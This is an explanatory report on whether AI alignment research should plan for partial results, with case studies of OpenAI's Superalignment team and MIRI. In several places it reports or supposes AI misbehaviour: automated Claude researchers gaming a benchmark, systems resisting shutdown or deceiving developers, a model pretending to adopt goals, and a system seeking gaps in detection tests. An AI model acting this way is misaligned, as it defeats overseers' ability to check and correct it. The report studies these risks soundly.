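# Does planning for partial success weaken the search for a full solution to AI alignment?

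## What does it mean to plan an alignment programme for partial success?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their developers and users intend. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They score a system's outputs and let an algorithm adjust its internal numbers until the scores improve. Good scores don't guarantee that the system will do what people want in cases nobody scored, and its behaviour in those cases gets harder to check as the system gets better. The post *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* explained in 2023 that the techniques of the time relied on human supervision, and that people cannot reliably supervise a system that outperforms them.

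### What a full solution would have to do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution to the alignment problem using two goals. The first, Safety, is to avoid a "loss of control", meaning a world in which AI systems have resisted shutdown, deceived their developers or grabbed resources, without anyone intending it, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors and humans are sidelined or dead. The second, Benefits, is to have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. For Carlsmith, people have solved the problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents and learn to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

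That last condition excludes some outcomes that most people would be glad to have. Carlsmith says that humanity has avoided the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, and has handled it if somebody builds them but can use them safely only for limited purposes, such as research in mathematics. But he doesn't require a solution to work for the most powerful AI that physics allows, to let careful developers keep up with the most reckless one, or to last forever. He reasons that people who had safe superintelligent help could use it to work on those stricter demands.

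From here on, "full solution" means a method that would ensure that AI systems far more capable than people reliably do what their developers and users intend. Reliability is an important part of this definition. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an early text on the subject, proposed a benchmark that isolates it. The task is to program an enormously powerful computer, with internet access, an automated factory and a great deal of money, to pursue one simple goal without fail, such as making as much diamond as possible. The benchmark tests only whether anyone could make a very capable system pursue a goal they had picked, and leaves aside which goals are good.

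Researchers disagree about how far off a full solution is. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in Transformer, reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads a large alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many current methods to stop working once they are. Even fairly optimistic accounts therefore leave open the problem of overseeing superhuman systems. That problem is a natural candidate for the hard part, meaning the subproblem on which a full solution most depends and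 which nobody yet knows how to attack.

### Why anyone would bet on a long shot

A moonshot is a research programme with a small chance of a very large success, in this case a full solution. The usual argument for backing moonshots comes from philanthropy, where it is called hits-based giving. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains it with two grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives 500 deaths prevented for both grants, so a funder who cares only about this expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. If the risky grant could prevent 6,000 deaths instead, the same funder would prefer it, even though it would still have a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

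The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had set out the approach in 2016 and said it was open to projects with a more than 90% chance of failure. It suspected that a few enormous successes account for a large share of the good that philanthropy does, and that they make up for the many projects that achieve nothing. As evidence, it cited past successes such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which people now credit with saving about a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. But these cases were chosen because they worked. Open Philanthropy conceded that survivorship bias was possible and that it did not know how many projects had failed for each one that succeeded, though it added that the pool from which it drew its examples was not huge.

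Coefficient Giving is a little more careful in the current version of the argument. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and it accepts this as a practical reason to sometimes favour safer projects. It has also changed one of its working principles. In 2016 it asked about a project's best and worst plausible cases, and it now also looks for projects "where even partial success could be highly valuable".

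Alignment funders have reason to want programmes that produce something useful even if they miss their main goal. A funder with a hundred unrelated grants can hope that one success will make up for the failures. Alignment moonshots all share the same goal, so if they all fail, there is no vaccine or new crop elsewhere in the portfolio to make up for the loss. The only value left is whatever the programmes produced along the way, which may not be much. For example, Coefficient Giving's list of bets that have yet to deliver includes its funding of gene-drive technology against malaria, which "has advanced the science" but has not yet saved lives.

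### Systems that fail softly, and programmes that do

The term "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant computing, a field in which engineers design machines to keep working when parts of them break. The field's name dates from the mid-1960s, according to Parhami's *From Defects to Failures*. A computer degrades gracefully, according to the dictionary entry *fail-soft*, when it continues to provide a reduced level of service despite a fault.

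A research programme degrades gracefully if it still yields something useful when it misses its main goal. The comparison with computer systems is only partly apt, because engineers who design for soft failure have a specification to work from. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* (Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka, 2017), for instance, deals with programs that, after certain faults, cannot return to a state that satisfies their whole original specification. Engineers can then list the requirements that such a program should still meet. Nobody has such a specification for a full solution to alignment, so if a research programme stops halfway, nobody can check how many of the requirements its results meet. It may not even be clear whether the results are steps towards a solution.

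Parhami's distinction between a degraded computer and a failed one does carry over well to research groups. He points out that a failed computer may still be "working", but it has failed because it does not deliver what people expect of it. Similarly, a research group can publish every month and hire every year and still have failed at what it set out to do.

The dispute over partial success is about how people should plan research. Whether an AI system should itself fail softly, for example by handing control back to a person when something goes wrong, is a separate engineering question, and the two have little to do with each other beyond the shared term.

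### Stages, by-products and substitutes

In this report, an intermediate payoff is a useful result that a programme delivers before or instead of its main goal. Staged value is a sequence of these payoffs that the programme's designers have planned on the way to the main goal. Whether this planning does any harm depends heavily on the kind of payoff.

Suppose that a team sets out to understand a neural network completely. A neural network is the kind of program behind current AI systems, a very large web of simple calculations whose settings come from training, so even its developers do not know how it arrives at its answers. The team hopes that people who could read a network from end to end would know whether it was doing what they wanted for the reasons they wanted, even when its outward behaviour did not reveal this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the aim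 as something like a highly accurate MRI scan of an AI model. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes full understanding as a moonshot and grants that it might not be possible, but defends the goal on the ground that research is about making "big bets with big payoffs".

Now suppose that the team falls short, but has three things to show for its work. The first is a complete account of one tiny network. This is a stage, meaning a result that the main goal needs anyway. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, one of the founders of this line of research, recommends understanding small portions of a network rigorously, then growing the portions. The OpenAI post applies the same plan to whole models, on the reasoning that a fully readable GPT-1, the small language model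 that OpenAI released in 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to make a readable GPT-2. The post also reports some progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen of a network's components, each with 64 channels, to account for one simple behaviour, and they left whole sections of the network unexplained. The newer method accounts for behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite like for like, as the post notes, because the newer method involves training new networks that are easier to read, whereas the older work studied an existing one.

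The team's second result is software for inspecting what goes on inside a network. The team had to write it for its own use, and other laboratories find it useful, so their benefit is a by-product that takes almost no extra work. But once outsiders depend on the software, they will ask for documentation, repairs and new features, and that extra work could take up half the team's week.

The third result is a detector that raises an alarm when a model shows one particular bad behaviour, such as lying to its user. Two team members built it in a few months by collecting examples of honest and dishonest answers and finding a pattern in the network's activity that separates them. The detector may work well, but it does not explain why the pattern is there or what else the network is doing, and the two were not working on the complete account while they built it. The detector is therefore a substitute,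 meaning a result that takes effort away from the main goal.

Each of these labels depends on what the team is trying to achieve. For a team that aims to monitor the AI systems companies already sell, the same detector would be a stage, perhaps the most important one, and the patient dissection of a tiny network would be the substitute. The label can also depend on a fact that nobody knows yet, so a team could classify its payoffs honestly at the start and still get them wrong. A commenter under the OpenAI post argues that full human understanding of an AI system is unattainable, because the system has absorbed more of the world's detail than any person can hold. If that is right, the complete account of a tiny network was never a stage towards complete understanding of a large one, and its worth depends on what else people can do with it.

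### The streetlight

People who distrust staged value often tell a joke that the quotation researcher O'Toole (2013) traced to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. A police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, looking for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. When the officer asks why he isn't looking there, the man says the light is better in the square.

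The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay, accuses most of the field of this, claiming that researchers are drawn to easy problems rather than to the plausible bottlenecks to human survival. The essay mostly takes this claim as given and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. A later reviewer replied that much of what the essay calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort will produce. The reviewer also has a point about the joke that gives the effect its name, in which a man searches in Copley Square, where the light is better, for money he knows he dropped on Atlantic Avenue. Alignment researchers do not know where the answer is, and if it could be in several places, it is sensible to start where they can see.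 The joke does fit a researcher who believes the answer lies elsewhere but keeps searching where it is easy.

A programme can arrive under the lamp without anyone choosing to go there. Research drift is a gradual change in what a programme works on, away from its stated goal and without a decision to change the goal. Take the team with the detector. Its funders like the detector, so it builds a second one for another behaviour, and then hires somebody who is good at building detectors. Three years later nobody is working on the complete account, although the team's website still promises one. Had the team met in the first year, concluded that complete understanding was out of reach and announced that it would build detectors from then on, that would have been a change of strategy, which may be wise or foolish but is not drift. (Some interpretability researchers have in fact announced a turn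 of this kind.)

### Insurance or distraction

The argument for planning for partial success is that very ambitious research programmes usually fail, and one that has arranged to produce useful results along the way loses less when it does. In alignment, partial results could be very valuable. Carlsmith sees a case for aiming first at an earlier milestone than superintelligence, namely safe access to AI systems that are nearer to human level but capable enough to improve the safety of later systems. A method that worked only on those systems would fall short of a full solution, but it might still be among the most useful things the field had produced. Carlsmith still works on the full problem, partly because he expects even those systems to be strongly superhuman in some areas.

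Critics of planning for partial success can accept that partial results are worth having, but they worry about how planning for them changes a programme. Work on the hard part of alignment does not produce results on a schedule, so a team that needs results will tend to choose tractable problems that do not matter much, and each choice will look reasonable at the time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* complained in 2023 that barely anyone was attacking the core difficulty, and that many researchers were refining techniques that might work then but would predictably fail on superhuman systems. The post was equally critical of theorists whose work had lost contact with real AI models. These theorists had not stayed on the hard part either, even though they did not have to produce intermediate results.

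The two sides will disagree about the imaginary team's detector. Someone who thinks in terms of insurance will be glad that it exists, since complete understanding may be impossible and a working detector has some value whichever side is right. A critic will want to know what its two builders would otherwise have done with those months, and whether they ever went back to the complete account.

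## What does staged value protect against, and when is it worth its cost?

An intermediate payoff protects against some kinds of failure but not others. If the imaginary team lost its funding next spring, its lie detector would still work. But if developers switched to a kind of AI system in which the detector's pattern never appears, the detector would be worthless, and perhaps so would the rest of the team's work. The benefit of staged value therefore depends on how moonshots tend to end.

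### Four ways to end with nothing

Staged value offers some protection if a project's central idea is wrong. If complete understanding of a large neural network is impossible, for instance, work that was only a step towards it loses its value, but software and data with other uses remain valuable. A clear account of why the idea failed would also spare other teams the same years of work. But a team can usually give such an account only if it has tested the parts of its idea separately, which takes planning.

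Even a sound idea for solving alignment can take too long to work out. Alignment research has an unknown deadline, because a full solution is no use if it arrives after somebody has built a superhuman system and lost control of it. An intermediate result helps with this risk only if people can use it on the systems that exist by then. A proof that is three-quarters finished wouldn't help, but a crude test that catches some dangerous models might. Good evidence that the problem is still unsolved might also help, if it persuades developers to wait.

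A project can also lose its support if a funder loses interest or the company hosting the team decides it has better uses for its computer chips. Intermediate payoffs save the most in this case, because losing support doesn't make the results less true. Published papers and released code stay available, and the researchers take what they know to their next jobs. Unfinished experiments and anything the team kept secret are mostly lost.

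Finally, AI systems can change so much that the work no longer applies to them. Only fairly general results would still apply, so anyone planning fallbacks faces a tradeoff. A tool designed around present models gives the best protection if time runs out soon, but it is also the first to become obsolete if AI develops in another direction.

### What Superalignment left behind

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that would have four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, check that the system was trustworthy, and then run it at enormous scale to do the rest of the research.

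In a footnote, OpenAI hoped that if the team did not reach very high confidence in its solutions, its findings would still let the company and the wider community "plan appropriately". This was a fallback of sorts, sensible for a programme that might run out of time, but little help against what actually happened.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned a few days later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant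 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and the bulk at the end. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". According to *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier.

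So Superalignment lost its host. Nobody had shown that its idea was wrong, and it had used less than a quarter of its time.

The main thing it left was a December 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, and measure how much better it performs than the weak model. This is a proxy task, a measurable task on present systems that researchers use to judge progress towards a goal they cannot yet test. Here, the goal is for people to supervise systems smarter than themselves. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team had more ambitious ideas but lacked the computing power to pursue them.

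Researchers still use the experiment. Leike moved to Anthropic and returned to it with Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's AI models, then worked on the problem, proposing their own ideas, running their own experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The experiment has outlasted the Superalignment team and is now used to test what the team originally wanted to build, an automated alignment researcher.

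There are good reasons not to read too much into that score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the researchers chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. The copies also cheated, though the researchers caught and disqualified those entries. On a set of mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their adaptation of the method was at fault, but they also say the copies' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they started from. A result that depends on such peculiarities can go out of date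 even when AI hasn't changed much.

Work in this line continues. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from August 2026, credits Leike and Sutskever with the idea of automating alignment research and describes AI agents that worked on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is one of a series of papers that refine the supervision method itself. OpenAI formed a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 and has since closed it too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes that team's job as promoting the company's stated mission, so it doesn't appear to have been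 a successor, despite its name.

Superalignment is therefore fairly good evidence for publishing early. It is weaker evidence that the surviving result is worth much, since all this activity concerns proxy tasks and nobody knows how well results on those tasks predict what will happen with superhuman systems.

### MIRI's two programmes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has run two alignment moonshots, and its clearest admission of failure covers only one of them.

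The older programme, agent foundations, became MIRI's main focus in 2013. It is the mathematical study of what any system needs in order to reason, make decisions and pursue goals, however it is built. A typical question from Demski's work, which he describes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), is when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve some property that matters for safety. He compares this to asking when one intelligence can trust another. The hard case is trusting something at least as intelligent as you are, because you cannot predict its actions in detail and have to rely on general principles.

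In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a second programme and kept most of that work secret. It wanted to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making "steady progress", though the concrete results disappointed it. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares could not tell whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. He also thought the research was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline.

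That programme faced nearly all the risks of a moonshot. Its theory may have been mistaken, its leaders thought they were running out of time, and it had bet on a different way of building AI from the one companies later scaled up. Because MIRI kept most of the work private, other researchers could not reuse parts of it or work out why it had failed. A MIRI employee, who stressed that this was a personal opinion, later said that another ambitious research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet at the time but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

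The same employee called agent foundations a "slam dunk", saying that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. MIRI published much more of this kind of work. In 2020, it found Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism the most interesting examples. Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism models how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you consider. Other theorists can use both, whatever happens to MIRI.

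But an employee is not a neutral judge, and ideas that help theorists think are far from being a method that a developer could apply. In a later strategy update, MIRI said that the field had made little progress relative to what was required, "including at MIRI". In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with the agent foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Lack of money does not explain the decision, since MIRI had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and had not needed to raise more for some time.

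The ideas from MIRI's agent foundations programme survived its end better than the team did. MIRI now gives priority to policy and communications, and argues for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The agent foundations researchers became independent. A month after losing his job, Demski had not found funding but intended to carry on with much the same research. Some of his former colleagues applied for funding through a new network called AFFINE. According to a comment under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, the network received relatively little, and the researchers still looked likely to apply individually.

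MIRI also gained something from the failure. Part of its case for a halt is that nobody is close to knowing how to align smarter-than-human systems, and its own years of trying are some of the evidence. OpenAI's footnote describes this kind of benefit, a finding that helps people plan because the problem remains unsolved. Its value depends on how serious the attempt was. One reader of the strategy update replied that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance through which light was supposed to travel, before Einstein did without it. On this view, MIRI's failure is better evidence about one set of assumptions than about whether anyone can solve the problem in time.

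### The break-even point

A little algebra is enough to work out how much of its chance of a full solution a programme should give up for results like these.

Let a full solution be worth 1. A programme that makes no plans for partial success has a chance p of finding one. A staged programme, which is designed to produce intermediate payoffs, may have a lower chance, p − d, where d is the dilution. If the staged programme fails, it still has a chance s of yielding a partial result, worth a fraction g of a full solution.

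Assume for now that the undiluted programme leaves nothing behind when it fails. Its expected value is then simply p. The expected value of the staged programme is

(p − d) + (1 − p + d)sg

where the first term is for success and the second is for failing with something to show. Staging pays if this is greater than p, which is the case when

d < (1 − p)sg / (1 − sg)

Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05) and, if it fails, staging gives it a 40% chance of a partial result worth 5% of a full solution. Then sg = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the break-even dilution is 0.019 / 0.98, or about 0.019. Staging is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of success by less than about 1.9 percentage points, which is 39% of the original 5%.

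If the partial result is instead worth only 0.25% of a full solution, so that sg = 0.001, the break-even dilution falls to just under 0.1 percentage points, or 2% of the programme's chance of success. On the crude assumption that this chance shrinks in proportion to the time a team spends on other things, the team could spend more than four months of the year on its fallbacks in the first case and about a week in the second.

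These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows p or the other values for any real alignment programme. But the formula shows where the disagreement lies. When p and sg are both small, the break-even dilution in percentage points is close to sg, regardless of p's exact value. A team has some control over s, since it can choose modest payoffs that it is fairly sure to deliver, but modest payoffs will usually have a low g. The answer therefore depends on how much an incomplete solution reduces the danger (g) and how strongly the search for intermediate payoffs diverts people from the main problem (d).

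The value of p matters a great deal when it is smaller than sg. The break-even dilution is then also larger than p, so staging is worthwhile even if it eliminates any chance of a full solution. With sg = 0.02 and a 1% chance of a full solution, a team that believed its own numbers should work only on the partial result. It would then be changing its goal, and it should say so. Someone who finds this conclusion absurd probably thinks that g is much lower than the example assumes.

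The assumption that an undiluted programme leaves nothing behind is also too harsh. Agent foundations produced concepts that other theorists took up, and nothing in MIRI's accounts suggests that it chose the research with a fallback in mind. Let u be the average value of what an undiluted programme leaves by accident when it fails. Staging then pays only if

d < (1 − p)(sg − u) / (1 − sg)

In the first example, accidental leftovers worth 0.01 would halve the break-even dilution to just under one percentage point. If they were worth 0.02, as much as the planned payoffs, staging would break even only if it caused no dilution. A programme that already publishes its methods and releases its code therefore has less to gain from staging than a secret one. Publishing takes little effort, so a secretive team might get much of the benefit that way without changing what it works on, unless it has good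 reasons for the secrecy.

The value of sg also averages over the different ways a programme can end. Suppose a payoff would be worth 0.04 if the host withdrew and nothing if AI systems changed. It averages 0.02 only if the two endings are equally likely. A team inside a company that might withdraw support can reasonably use a high figure. A team that mostly fears a change in how people build AI should use a much lower one for any tool that depends on present models, even if the tool works well today.

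So far d has been a loss, but it can also be negative, meaning that staging raises the chance of a full solution. A team that has to produce something usable along the way may discover a mistake in its second year instead of its fifth. If staging raised the chance from 5% to 6%, it would be worth doing even if the partial results had no value. Demski came away from MIRI with the impression that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, although he notes that some people at MIRI disagreed. This is one researcher's impression and concerns secrecy more than staging, but it fits what happened to the 2017 programme, which went from steady progress to failure in a year. Its director could not say what had gone wrong. With smaller results along the way, he might have been able to tell whether the fault lay in the theory or in MIRI's execution.

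But early feedback helps only if it is about the main problem. The copies of Claude that ignored the weak teacher got prompt, exact feedback, and it led them away from the question the researchers cared about.

Automation could also lower d. Wen and colleagues point out that time researchers spend on well-specified problems is time they can't spend on vaguer, riskier ones. Their AI agents cost about $22 an hour. If similar agents can produce the intermediate payoffs, researchers can keep working on the hard part, and the dilution may be small. But somebody still has to design tests that the agents cannot game, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. A programme that automates its fallbacks could therefore still have its best people spending their time checking the agents' work.

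## Does an incomplete solution reduce the risk at all?

Whether staged value passes the break-even test depends largely on how much a partial result is worth. Some researchers would say almost nothing, because they expect a nearly aligned superhuman AI to be about as dangerous as an unaligned one. Others expect each improvement in alignment to lower the risk a little.

### When a plan needs all of its parts

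Suppose a plan for alignment has three subproblems, A, B and C, and works only if researchers solve all three. A and B are difficult, but people know how to start on them, and C is the hardest. On the all-or-nothing view, years of progress on A and B do not reduce the risk at all if nobody solves C.

People who hold this view may also make the stronger claim that solving 90% of the problem leaves an AI about 0% aligned. Researchers might understand nearly everything about a neural network, and even know how to write down human values as a goal for it, but be unable to tell whether it is only pretending to have adopted that goal. If the system is superhuman and is pretending, they lose control when they run it, just as they would have if they had understood nothing.

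Suppose researchers have independent chances of 0.9 of solving A, 0.9 of solving B and 0.05 of solving C. The plan's chance of working is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405, or about 4%. Raising the chance for A by 0.1, to certainty, lifts the total to 0.045, a gain of 0.45 percentage points. Raising the chance for C by 0.1 instead lifts the total to 0.1215, a gain of 8.1 points, or eighteen times as much. A team that solved both A and B would still have only a 5% chance of success.

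This doesn't quite prove that everyone should work on C. If raising A by 0.1 takes less than an eighteenth of the effort of raising C by 0.1, working on A is better. But a team can raise A by that much only once, because a probability can't exceed 1.

Sceptics of the all-or-nothing view argue, for two reasons, that A and B keep some value even if nobody solves C. The first is that A and B may also be parts of a different plan. Suppose another subproblem, D, would do in place of C, and researchers have a 0.05 chance of solving that too. The chance of solving at least one of C and D is 0.0975, so the overall chance nearly doubles, to 7.9%. Making A certain to be solved now adds 0.88 percentage points instead of 0.45, but raising the chance of solving C by 0.1 still adds 7.7. On these numbers, C would need twelve such substitutes before work on A was worth as much as work on C. This argument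 therefore supports work on the easy parts only if there are many possible routes to a solution.

The other reason is that C may be partly solvable. C could be the principal-agent problem, which is how to make sure that someone acting for you serves your interests when you can't watch everything they do. Nobody has solved it for people, and a good part of the world economy goes to containing the damage. People get by with partial solutions such as contracts and audits. A partial solution for AI might be incentives that limit how much harm a system can do while appearing helpful. It would probably work better alongside tools for reading what the system has learned (A) and for noticing when it is in a situation unlike its training (B).

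Defenders of the all-or-nothing view reply that the principal-agent problem is more or less the whole of alignment, so listing it as one part among three doesn't divide the problem up. They also distinguish alignment from ordinary business, where a firm can solve half its problems and still make some money. This distinction depends on what a failed AI could do. A dishonest employee can ruin a company but can't take over the world, which is partly why society survives its imperfect solutions to the principal-agent problem.

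### Odds that improve by degrees

Rohin Shah, who leads research on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, defended the gradual view in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The post explains why the company's interpretability team turned to more practical work. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who wants the field to aim at a scientific understanding of intelligence, had commented that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Shah objected that many people think modest improvements can substantially reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way.

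When Ngo pressed him, Shah said that he was a strong believer in "logistic success curves for complex situations". A logistic curve is S-shaped. Let x be the amount of progress people have made, measured against the difficulty of the problem, so that x = 0 means an even chance of success. The chance of success is then

1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where e is about 2.718. At the middle of the curve, one unit of progress takes the chance from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points. Far down the curve, at x = −5, the chance is 0.7%, and one more unit takes it to 1.8%, a gain of about 1 point. Shah reasons that if civilisation is somewhere near the middle, there should be many things that people can do to improve its chances, and ordinary engineering should be among them. *Success without dignity*, an earlier essay, makes the same point about the risk of AI takeover: *Success without dignity* says that "we aren't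 stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", so every bit of improvement helps.

The curve also gives a rough value for partial results. At the middle, a full solution would add 50 points, so one unit of progress, which adds 23, is worth 0.46 of a full solution. But one unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, and the imaginary team's lie detector would surely contribute much less. A tenth of a unit adds 2.5 points at the middle, or 5% of what a full solution would add. At x = −5 it adds 0.07 points, which is less than a thousandth. Two people who agree about how well the detector works could therefore value it very differently if they disagree about where on the curve we are.

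At the bottom of the curve, however, the early units add little by themselves but are needed to reach the later ones, which add more. Starting from x = −5, the first unit adds about 1 point, the second 3, the third 7, the fourth 15 and the fifth 23. Someone who thinks the chances are very poor can therefore still have a good reason to do incremental work, provided there is time for enough of it and each result builds on the last.

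Shah acknowledged that his argument could fail in some situations, though he called them "kinda exotic". The problem might be either very easy or very hard, with little chance of anything in between. People might be almost unable to tell which changes are improvements. Or the chances of success might be very poor today, but there might be so much time left that the necessary science will get done anyway.

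Ngo's position is close to the second exception. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, so he doesn't think the problem is hopeless. But he says he can't tell whether much of the field's work, including standard training on human feedback and tests of dangerous behaviour, helps, harms or has no net effect. He makes exceptions for agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Shah agrees that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects the work as a whole to reduce the risk considerably. The logistic curve can't settle this disagreement, because it shows the value of a unit of progress but not whether a given project makes any.

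### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Both views are easier to judge if we treat the difficulty of alignment as unknown. *Paths and waystations*, the third essay in Carlsmith's series on the alignment problem, separates the "problem profile" from the "competence profile". The problem profile is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which kinds of training produce systems that scheme against their developers. People can't change those facts, but they can widen the competence profile, which is the range of problem profiles that civilisation would survive. Carlsmith calculates the overall chance of avoiding failure by multiplying the probability of each problem profile by the chance of coping with it, then adding up the results.

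Carlsmith concludes that the aim should be to raise competence at the margin, wherever doing so adds most to this sum. He thinks that trying to guarantee safety, however hard the problem proves, may be a poor use of extra effort. Somebody who insists on provably safe AI systems, for example, may neglect less elegant methods that would have helped. Besides technical methods, he counts better ways of measuring risk and a greater ability to hold back dangerous development as competence. A project that falls short of a full solution can therefore still help if it shows developers where to stop.

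There is a strong argument for valuing partial results even if alignment is all-or-nothing. Suppose success requires some fixed amount of work between 0 and 100 units, and nobody has any idea how much. Each unit up to 100 then adds one percentage point to the chance of having done enough. In hindsight only one unit will have made the difference, but nobody could have known which. The argument assumes that all the units count towards the same threshold. If success instead requires solving several separate problems, and only one remains unsolved, more work on the others doesn't help.

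The value of partial progress also depends on why someone is uncertain. Take two people who both put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 70%. The first thinks civilisation is at the 70% point on a logistic curve, where one more unit of progress would raise the chance to 86%. The second thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy (x = 5 on the same curve) and a 30% chance that it is very hard (x = −5). One more unit raises this person's figure by only 0.6 points, because it is unnecessary if alignment is easy and far too little if it is hard. This is Shah's two-peaked exception, and the 70/30 split is his illustration. Journalists and surveys often ask researchers to estimate the risk, but the answers reveal very little about what those researchers should think of partial results.

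Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* described the same uncertainty in 2023 with three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic expected its safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would try to show that safety techniques don't work and warn others.

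A failed technique would then be evidence of how hard alignment is, much as MIRI's own failure supports its case for a halt. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment*, a 2026 post, argues that the right response depends on that difficulty. If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, the sensible response is to spend on that scale. If it is close to impossible, the only rational course, in its view, is to enforce a pause before anyone builds AI at or above human level.

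Carlsmith qualifies his own argument because he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he dislikes that many approaches seem to amount to a plan to die if it is. A programme that always puts its next unit of effort where it adds most could end up with nothing to offer in those cases. Even if each team chooses sensibly, the field as a whole might still leave the hard cases uncovered, so his argument supports having some people, but not everyone, work on partial results.

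### When 90% is worth nothing

An imperfect safeguard can be useful even if people may not survive a failure, which is the starting premise of the all-or-nothing view. If developers build one dangerous model, a test with a 50% chance of catching it halves the risk, even though a miss would be fatal. If they build ten such models, the chance of catching them all is only about 0.1%. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models gives them a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and one that catches 99% gives them a 90% chance. When developers build many dangerous models, most of the benefit can therefore come from the last few percentage points of reliability.

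These figures are based on random misses, so they could understate the risk from a capable system that tries to escape detection. Such a system would look for cases the test doesn't cover. If it could reliably find them, a test with a 90% success rate on ordinary models might never catch it. So the all-or-nothing view holds only if failures are final and there are either many trials or a system that exploits the remaining gaps.

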